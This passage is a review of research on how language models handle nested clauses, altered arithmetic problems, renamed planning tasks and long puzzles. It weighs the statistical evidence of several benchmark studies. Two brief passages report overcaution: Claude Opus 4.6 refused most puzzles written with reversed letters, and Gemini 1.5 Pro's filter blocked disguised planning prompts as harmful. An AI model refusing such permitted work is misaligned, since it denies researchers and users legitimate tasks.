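The plausibility of a sentence can also affect how well a model understands it. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one clause sits inside another, and the reader has to work out which noun goes with which verb. For *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 such sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half describe plausible events, and half describe implausible ones, such as a bicycle orbiting an ambulance. Easy questions ask who did what, medium ones ask for a count or one further link, and hard ones ask about chains of causes and consequences. A model that relied only on grammar should do equally well on both halves.

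On hard questions about sentences with six nested clauses, turning on thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. The table shows accuracy on plausible sentences minus accuracy on implausible ones at this depth, in percentage points, without and then with thinking. The last column is a simple average because there are equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions.

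| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.9 → 2.7 | −1.7 → 13.1 | 2.4 → −2.0 | 12.9 → 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9 → 10.1 | 12.6 → 19.8 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 11.8 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 25.5 → 20.7 | −0.4 → 8.6 | 2.0 → 17.1 | 9.0 → 15.5 |

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that thinking reduced Claude's reliance on plausible content but not Gemini's or DeepSeek's. The averages support this, but the pattern depends on difficulty. In all three families, the gap narrowed on easy questions and widened on medium ones, and Claude differed from the others only on hard questions.

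The small gaps on hard questions for models without thinking are also misleading. Gemini answered only about 7% of these questions correctly, which left almost no room for a difference. The category also combines two kinds of question on which plausibility had opposite effects. Across the three models without thinking, accuracy on questions about consequences was higher for implausible sentences (20.4%) than for plausible ones (14.8%), apparently because familiar associations led to wrong answers.

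Claude and Gemini were each tested using the same weights with and without thinking, but DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are different models. The prompt also forbade explanations, so "without thinking" means without any written working, and an ordinary request to think step by step might have produced some of the gain. The implausible sentences also differ from the plausible ones in wording, since they contain unusual phrases such as "lane-split past". Some of the counting questions are ambiguous. For a sentence in which a lawyer "prepared his case", the correct number of entities is three in the answer key but four in the paper's discussion. The reasoning models answered four because they counted the case.

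The bicycle sentence shows the error more clearly. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", although the grammar requires "orbited". In its chain of thought, Gemini chose that verb because it made sense for a bicycle. McCoy and colleagues could only suspect this kind of preference in o1-preview.

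## School arithmetic with changed numbers and irrelevant details

If models do better on likely text, they may also do better on mathematics problems that resemble ones from their training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested this on school arithmetic problems by changing names and numbers, which should not affect the method, and by adding details that should not affect the answer. Accuracy usually fell, and it fell steeply with the added details. They concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from training instead of reasoning.

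### Three ways to change a question

The questions came from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only the four basic operations of arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The resulting 5,000 questions take the same steps to solve as the originals. The researchers tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. They began each prompt with eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

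They also made some questions harder. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The hardest version lowers the price again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill over $10, so the same call costs $18.

The third change was a clause that sounds relevant but makes no difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues called these questions GSM-NoOp, after the programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing. One example, slightly shortened, looks like this:

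- Without the clause: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have?
- With the clause: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

The answer to both versions is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. On the version with the clause about five small kiwis, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted those five and answered 185.

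The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Hardest version | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered average accuracy for 22 of the 25 models tested, though GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points. Adding conditions greatly reduced the accuracy of small models but barely affected o1-preview. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered the accuracy of every model.

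Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training data rarely includes unnecessary information, so models learned to turn every statement into a calculation. For example, models subtract when told that some of the fruit is smaller, and multiply at any mention of a discount. As further evidence, the researchers replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause. This did not restore the lost accuracy, although it helped some of the weaker models considerably.

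### The drop from new numbers

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the effect of new names and numbers. They reran 20 of the 21 open-weight models on the 100 original questions and the 5,000 new ones.

Those 5,000 answers are not 5,000 separate pieces of evidence. A model that misunderstands the kiwi question will probably fail most of its 50 versions, and the later failures add little to the first. Długosz and colleagues therefore gave each template its own level of difficulty:

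log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of using a new version

They estimated this effect 2,000 times for each model, each time with a new random selection of templates, to see how much the estimate depended on the choice of questions.

Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant effect. With 20 tests, one false alarm is likely even if there is no effect. After a correction for this, only Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still showed a significant effect. Its score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

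The other models may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions, and 100 templates are too few to reliably detect a drop of two or three points. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions and any accidental difference between the old and new sets would affect them all.

Długosz and colleagues found one such difference: the new questions contain larger numbers. They measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits in each question. The kiwi question scores log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4, and would score about 5.4 with 440 and 580. Once they accounted for number size, the effect of new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

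Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility and judged it unimportant. In solutions by Gemma 2 9B, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. This small difference grows over several steps. If errors are independent, about 96% of four-step solutions would have no calculation errors on GSM8K, compared with 93% on the new questions.

The effect also depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in four ways, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a written solution. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant with any of the four. Phi-2's drop remained when it wrote its solutions in ordinary language but disappeared when it wrote programs and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that calculation errors caused the drop. The drops were likely to shrink somewhat anyway, because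 the team tried the new prompts only on models that had already shown a large drop, and large drops are partly due to chance. Rewriting the examples could affect accuracy more than changing the numbers did. One of the ordinary-language versions lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the *original* questions from 55% to 21%.

The rerun also casts doubt on some of the published scores. In the original study, the base version of Gemma 2 9B scored the same as the instruction-tuned version, on both the original questions and the new ones. In the rerun, the two versions scored 69% and 86% on the original questions.

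In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique by Ivanova and colleagues (2025), but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that understands a question should answer every version of it correctly, so any variation is a sign of fragility. Gemma 2 9B got some versions right and others wrong when only the names changed. This shows that irrelevant wording affects the model's answers, but it doesn't show why, because a model that matches patterns and one that uses a sound method but sometimes makes mistakes would both behave this way.

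Newer small models still tend to score slightly lower on new versions of GSM8K questions. In a preliminary experiment for *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested 21 models with up to 15 billion parameters. Nineteen scored lower on the new versions than on the GSM8K test set, by at most 6.7 points. Part of that gap may come from the choice of questions, since the new versions are based on only 100 of the test set's 1,319 questions.

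The effect of extra conditions has changed more. In the older results, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 37.5% on the hardest version. In the newer results, Phi-4-mini's fell from 86.5% to 63.5%, and that of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a reasoning model of the same size, fell from 91.5% to 85.3%. Reasoning training probably accounts for much of the difference between the two Phi-4 models.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

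Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, which had caused by far the largest drops in the stronger models. Independent researchers tested them in 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. They removed malformed ones, and accuracy on the remaining 945 fell about as far as in the original study.

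But many of the clauses could reasonably change the answer. In one, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. Another gave last month's sale price for an item whose current price was already in the question.

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, label each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 irrelevant. One of these mentioned a discount on orders of 50 or more when the customer was buying fewer. On the 117 questions with these clauses, the drop almost disappeared. The models scored zero to two points lower than without a clause, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

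GPT-4o's result is the most informative because it shows how an older model does on the repaired test. The researchers used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared. It had no reasoning training of the kind o1 received, but it also passed. The choice of clauses therefore seems to explain more of the original drop than the change in model generation does. The newer models still lost accuracy on the unfiltered clauses.

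On this account, a model that uses an ambiguous detail is making a sensible guess, because details in school problems usually matter. The argument for this account has several weaknesses.

The retest's 117 questions are enough to rule out a 30-point drop in accuracy, but not a small one. At 95% accuracy, the margin of error is about four points in either direction, or wider if several questions share a template.

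Using a model as the auditor is a more serious problem. GPT-5.5 may have labeled a clause ambiguous because the clause would have misled it. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, such a filter removes the questions that the tested models would fail, and the drop disappears whether or not the clauses were ambiguous. Giving the rejected questions to people, which the retest did not do, would help to settle this. If people also act on the extra details, the models' reading is reasonable.

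Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so little agreement, "truly irrelevant" is a loose category. The drop also disappeared on Claude's selection, which limits how much this weakens the main result. But Claude had written the clauses and was one of the models tested, so it was not an independent judge.

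Nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous, but the three examples in the paper suggest that some were. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider the donation irrelevant, so their answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is a plausible reading given the word "if".

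Another example is unambiguous. It asks what a customer should pay now and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview wrongly took 10% off today's prices, so ambiguity can't explain every error in the original study. It also can't easily explain why o1-preview scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o on the same clauses, unless the two models interpret ambiguous questions differently.

In formal logic, fixed rules determine whether a statement affects the conclusion, so irrelevance is easier to guarantee. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 distracting statements to logic problems, with 576 problems at each level. Accuracy declined, though less for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 than for the other models. So distracting statements can still cause errors in recent models when the problems are hard enough.

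### Renamed variables and reworded problems

School arithmetic is now so easy for the best models that ceiling effects are likely. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) used much harder problems in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, set between 1938 and 2024, and made five new versions of each. Four versions renamed the variables, and the fifth changed the constants.

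OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5% of the original problems. Giving the variables long descriptive names made no significant difference, but replacing their names with random strings of characters lowered its score by 4.7 percentage points. Renaming variables doesn't change the mathematics, so this is good evidence that notation still affected a strong reasoning model.

Replacing names with random strings reduced GPT-4o's score proportionally more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-4o had solved about 6.5% of the original problems and lost 1.8 points, more than a quarter of its score. Gemini had solved 78.3% and lost 5.4 points, or 7% of its score.

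o3 scored 12.9 points lower on Putnam problems when their constants were changed, but the drop is hard to interpret. Models may partly remember the original solutions, many of which have been public for decades. However, o3 wrote the new versions and their solutions, and other runs of o3 did most of the checking, so some of the new problems may be harder than the originals or have wrong official answers. The paper also reports the drop inconsistently, as 12.9 points in the main results and 10.3 in the discussion.

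In their main experiment, Kirtane and colleagues rewrote only the story and variable names in 130 high-school problems, keeping the numbers and answers the same. They made four versions of each problem and tested 34 models. Most did worse on the reworded problems. The largest drop was 11.5 percentage points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two Claude models each dropped 3.3 points, GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly from 96.1% to 96.4%.

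GPT-5's score changed by the equivalent of one problem in 130. The study reports no significance tests, and its 520 rewordings come from far fewer questions. A drop of two or three points in a single model is therefore weak evidence, although the large drops in some very small models are more convincing.

At least one rewording also changed the problem. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on 4x additional dogs or x of Nate's dogs went to Denali. The answer is x = 5, which makes the ratio 36 to 12 in the first case and 21 to 7 in the second, both equal to 3 to 1.

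In the reworded version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of first editions to signed copies would be the same if Alice acquired 4y more first editions or if Bob gave her y signed copies. Signed copies don't add to Alice's first editions, so the second ratio, read literally, is 16 to 12 − y. That makes y equal to 8, with ratios of 48 to 12 and 16 to 4. The official answer is still 5, so a careful reader's answer of 8 would count as wrong.

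This is the paper's main example of a rewording that preserves meaning. Kirtane and colleagues chose this style after a trial on a single problem, apparently this one, in which GPT-4o's score fell from five correct answers in five attempts to one.

### Several problems in one prompt

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of distraction. They had models solve several unrelated AIME 2024 problems in order, in a single reply, and scored only the last one.

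Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did well on four problems in a row. All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem. The abstract also reports a decline for Claude Opus 4.6, although the conclusion mentions only the open-weight models. The researchers counted replies that ran out of space as correct, so length limits can't explain the decline.

Golikov and colleagues attribute the worse results on the last problem to the models' attention, which carries information between tokens. In the models they could inspect, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model might also do worse on the last problem if it wrote less working for each problem when it had several to solve.

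The same team also disguised single problems, for example by reversing the letters of every word, and told the models how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 52% is poor evidence about how well Claude reasons, because Claude refused to answer most of the prompts with rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attempts to get around its rules.

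## Planning: from almost no solved tasks to the level of specialised software

Renaming the parts of a problem has affected language models' results much more in planning than in mathematics. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from one situation to another. Between 2022 and 2024, a group based at Arizona State University argued that language models cannot plan, partly because models that solved some simple tasks failed almost completely once the names changed. Reasoning models have since matched specialised planning software on far harder tasks. Most still do worse without meaningful names, though the strongest does only slightly worse.

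### A planning task with three blocks

A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. A task might start with block C on block A, and A and B on the table, with the goal of having A on B and B on C.

The four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting a block down on the table, unstacking a block from another, and stacking a block on another. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are true afterwards. The hand can pick up block A only if the hand is empty and A is on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the hand is holding A.

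| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when that action is taken and the goal is true at the end. A plan that starts with "pick up A" is invalid because C is still on top of A.

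Completing one half of the goal first can also block the other. After step 2, the hand could stack A on B immediately, but B could not then go onto C until A came off again. A plan with this detour is valid but takes ten actions. The six-action plan is optimal, meaning that no valid plan is shorter.

A simple program can check a plan by following it one action at a time. Finding a plan is harder. Researchers have written programs called planners to do it, and usually describe tasks to them in a formal language called PDDL.

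### The claim that language models cannot plan

The group's main evidence came from a set of tests introduced in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). It includes 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, and the prompt explains the rules in ordinary English. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, early 2023) reported that models produced a valid plan about 3% of the time. A later version of the study included GPT-4, which averaged about 12% across several kinds of task.

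GPT-4 did best on Blocksworld, where it solved 210 of the 600 tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave one of these tasks to each of 50 people, and 39 found a valid plan.

The group then disguised the tasks by renaming things. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block that is on another block "craves" it. The rules and solutions are otherwise the same. Such renaming makes no difference to a planner, so Drew McDermott introduced it into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the planners did not rely on knowledge of a particular domain (a type of task with its own rules, such as Blocksworld).

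GPT-4 solved 210 tasks in ordinary Blocksworld, but only 1 when misleading words replaced the usual names. With random strings of letters and digits as names, it solved none. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes on ordinary Blocksworld probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should not depend on names.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made this a general claim. They described what models do as "approximate retrieval", meaning that models produce something that resembles plans in their training data. On this view, a model may be able to list the steps a wedding involves but be unable to arrange them so that none prevents a later one. The wedding plan can still look fine because nobody tests whether each step is possible when its turn comes. They also argued that a model that takes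 the same time to produce every token cannot be doing principled reasoning, because harder problems need more work.

The claim was about models working alone. When GPT-4 received feedback from a checking program on the errors in its plans and could try again up to 15 times, it solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld tasks that it had previously failed. On Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 5 of 50.

The evidence of failure was strong, because software checked the plans and later models had the same problem. By September 2024, Llama 3.1 405B had the best score on ordinary Blocksworld, 62.6%, and no chat model in the group's comparison had reached 5% on the Mystery version. Gemini 1.5 Pro had no Mystery score because its safety filter blocked the prompts as potentially harmful.

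The evidence for the explanation was weaker. People might also make more mistakes when reasoning about provinces and cravings than about blocks, and the study tested them only on the ordinary version. The best support for the group's view is that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery tasks even when the prompt explained what every disguised term meant. If GPT-4 could translate the task and then plan, it should have come close to its score on the ordinary version.

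In one of the 2023 results, training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved tasks raised its score from 6 to 122 out of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues described this effect as limited because GPT-3 still solved only about 20% of the tasks, but in hindsight a twentyfold increase from a small amount of training looks more significant.

### The same group tests o1

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview within about a week of its release. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, 52.8% of the Mystery tasks and 37.3% of the tasks with random strings for names. A fuller study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane. o1-preview solved 94% of those tasks with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

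So the near-total failure on disguised tasks had ended with the first reasoning model, but the effect of names was still large. The group also found other weaknesses:

- On 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved 23.6%.
- On 100 tasks with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. For most of the others it returned an empty plan without explanation.
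- With random names, it wrongly called 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible.

The result on long tasks may partly reflect a limit on how much the model could reason. The number of reasoning tokens levelled off as tasks got longer, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped it in this early version.

They also objected to the price of o1-preview. Running it on 100 tasks cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free planner, solved every task in a fraction of a second on a personal computer.

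The group did not treat these results as refuting its earlier claim. It classed o1 as a "large reasoning model", different in kind from the models it had written about. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, but it is consistent with the 2024 argument about computation, since a reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues had excluded this case in a footnote, arguing that training on step-by-step data changes the original problem.

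### Eight competition domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested later models on much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 actions. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some have plans of more than 1,000 actions.

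Each model received the task in PDDL, with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a planner. A program called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

They also ran every task with random strings in place of all the names. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

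| System | Standard names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

These results overturn the claim that language models cannot plan, if the claim covers reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all solved many tasks that were new, long and stripped of meaningful names. Some of their valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

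The old claim has held up well for chat models without reasoning training. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, only four months before GPT-5, solved 20 standard tasks and no disguised ones. Time therefore explains little of the jump between the two models. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump to GPT-5's training for reasoning, which is likely, although the models may differ in other ways.

The results are stronger evidence that Gemini roughly matches the best planner than that it beats it. Gemini solved 11 more tasks out of 360, with one attempt at each, and its lead depends on which domains are in the test. The next table compares the two by domain. Its last column shows whether Gemini identified the domain when the names were random.

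| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to set places) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
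| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

Each system did better than the other in four domains. Gemini's largest leads were in Childsnack and Spanner, which involve repeating similar sequences of actions. Without those two domains, the planner would have solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156.

The solutions may also involve less searching than their length suggests. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method always works and needs little foresight, even when it produces a very long plan. Gemini did much worse on Sokoban, where boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a careless move can be impossible to undo. Long solutions to simple puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi have caused a separate dispute about reasoning models.

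### What meaningful names still contribute

Every model that solved any standard tasks solved fewer with random names, so the 2023 effect still holds in direction, but its size has changed greatly. GPT-4 lost nearly everything on PlanBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 of 245 tasks on a harder test. Reasoning training does not guarantee such a small loss, since DeepSeek-R1 lost two-fifths of its tasks. The loss has not shrunk steadily with each release either, as Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12% and Gemini 3 Pro lost 13%.

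A model might cope with random names by recognising a familiar domain despite them. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought for this and found that the model consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. It could recognise Sokoban, for example, from a grid with objects to push. Once it had identified a domain, it could use whatever it had learned about that domain in training.

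Gemini lost 7 of 141 tasks in the domains it did not recognise and 7 of 104 in the ones it did. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more in the domains it did not recognise. This is good evidence that Gemini does not need to identify a domain to plan in it, although a model might use a resemblance without mentioning it in its chain of thought. The figures for single domains are also noisy. In Transport, for example, Gemini solved four more tasks with random names.

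The names matter more than the scores show, because Gemini also wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of the remaining drop in score. As with o1-preview's acronyms, the familiar version of a task takes fewer reasoning tokens even when accuracy is similar.

### Cost and guarantees

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time, so a comparison with equal resources would heavily favour the planners.

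Language models are also not guaranteed to produce a valid plan, or to find one if it exists. The study used VAL to reject invalid plans. Relying on a checker limits the practical value of the result, because a checker needs a formal description of the task, and anyone who has that description can also give it to a planner. Models would be most useful for tasks described only in ordinary language, which the study did not test.

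Any valid plan counted, even if a shorter one existed, and Gemini's method of clearing all the blocks onto the table will often take more actions than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues write that planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

### A large drop in a study from October 2026

The results of a more recent study seem at first to differ from the earlier findings. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld tasks and gradually replaced the names of actions and predicates (the terms for facts such as "on the table") with meaningless ones. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 47.5% when half were replaced and 40.0% when all were.

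The design is good for measuring the effect of names because every version has the same 40 tasks and the same solutions. With so few tasks, however, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval is 52% to 80% for the first score and 26% to 55% for the last.

The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 chat model without the reasoning training of later Qwen models. Debnath and colleagues limited its output to 2,048 tokens and told it to think through each change but return only the list of actions. It therefore had little or no room to write out its reasoning, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used 30 times as many tokens on reasoning alone.

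The model and settings can plausibly explain why the drop was so much larger than Gemini's. Separating their effects would require running Qwen 2.5 with more space, or a newer model under the same conditions. Debnath and colleagues make no claim about the strongest commercial models, which they lacked the resources to test. The study shows that names still affect the performance of a 2024 chat model. Like much of this research, it was published well after the model it tested was released.

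Even for Qwen 2.5, the size of the effect is not settled. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the model solved 30% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of a set of Mystery tasks. The two sets contained different tasks, so this comparison tests renaming less well than the main experiment, but Debnath and colleagues could not explain the result. Some failures in the main experiment were also malformed actions, which the model could have produced by miscopying an unfamiliar name into an otherwise sound plan.

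### GPT-5.4's low scores

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report much worse results for a newer model in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. They built a system in which a language model translates a task into PDDL and a planner solves it. To show what the system adds, they also asked the models to plan unaided. The table shows the unaided success rates in percent on four sets of tasks from PlanBench. Depots combines stacking with deliveries.

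| Model | Depots | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Disguised Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.3 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% on the four sets, while GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6%. Such a large drop in planning ability between releases would be strange.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 was not reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, its default reasoning effort is "none", whereas GPT-5 mini reasons by default. La Malfa and colleagues do not state what effort they used and may have kept the defaults.

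The scores fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 fell from 49.3% on ordinary Logistics to 7.3% on the disguised version, a steep drop like those of older chat models. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none" as a replacement for GPT-4.1, which solved no disguised tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' test. To replace o3, a reasoning model, it recommends GPT-5.4 with medium or high effort.

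However, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% on a test of arranging meetings in different places, while GPT-5 mini scored 24%. La Malfa and colleagues regard that test as closer to satisfying a set of constraints than to planning a long sequence of actions, so reasoning may matter less there. Still, a missing chain of thought can't explain every difference between the two models.

Another weakness is that the plans were graded by GPT-5 mini, which compared them with a reference answer, and not by a program that checks each action. Many tasks have several valid plans, so the judge could wrongly reject one that differs from the reference. When the researchers repeated the grading of GPT-5.4's answers, its PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 points. That variation is far too small to explain the gap to Gemini 3 Flash, but repeating the grading would not reveal a consistent bias against the way GPT-5.4 writes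 its plans. Running GPT-5.4 again at medium effort, with VAL checking the plans, would test both explanations.

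## Tower of Hanoi and other long puzzles: a failure reported in reasoning models

The earlier findings came mostly from chat models and were then retested on reasoning models, but this one was first reported in reasoning models. In June 2025, a group at Apple that included some of the GSM-Symbolic researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that these models solved small versions of four puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. The paper started an argument over whether the fault lay in the models' reasoning or in the test.

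### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Freeing the largest disk means first moving all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to come back on top of it:

moves for N disks = 2 × (moves for N − 1 disks) + 1

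One disk takes 1 move, two take 3 and three take 7. In general, N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

The other puzzles grow more slowly:

- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap ends by sliding or jumping into the one empty space. Four of each color need 24 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
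- Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld from the planning tests.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only for accuracy.

"The Illusion of Thinking" describes three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, every model scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

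Two other results seemed harder to explain away. First, chains of thought grew longer as the puzzle grew, but became shorter near the size at which accuracy reached zero, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was clearest in o3-mini. Second, the models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models lack general problem-solving ability and are poor at carrying out exact steps.

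### How small errors add up

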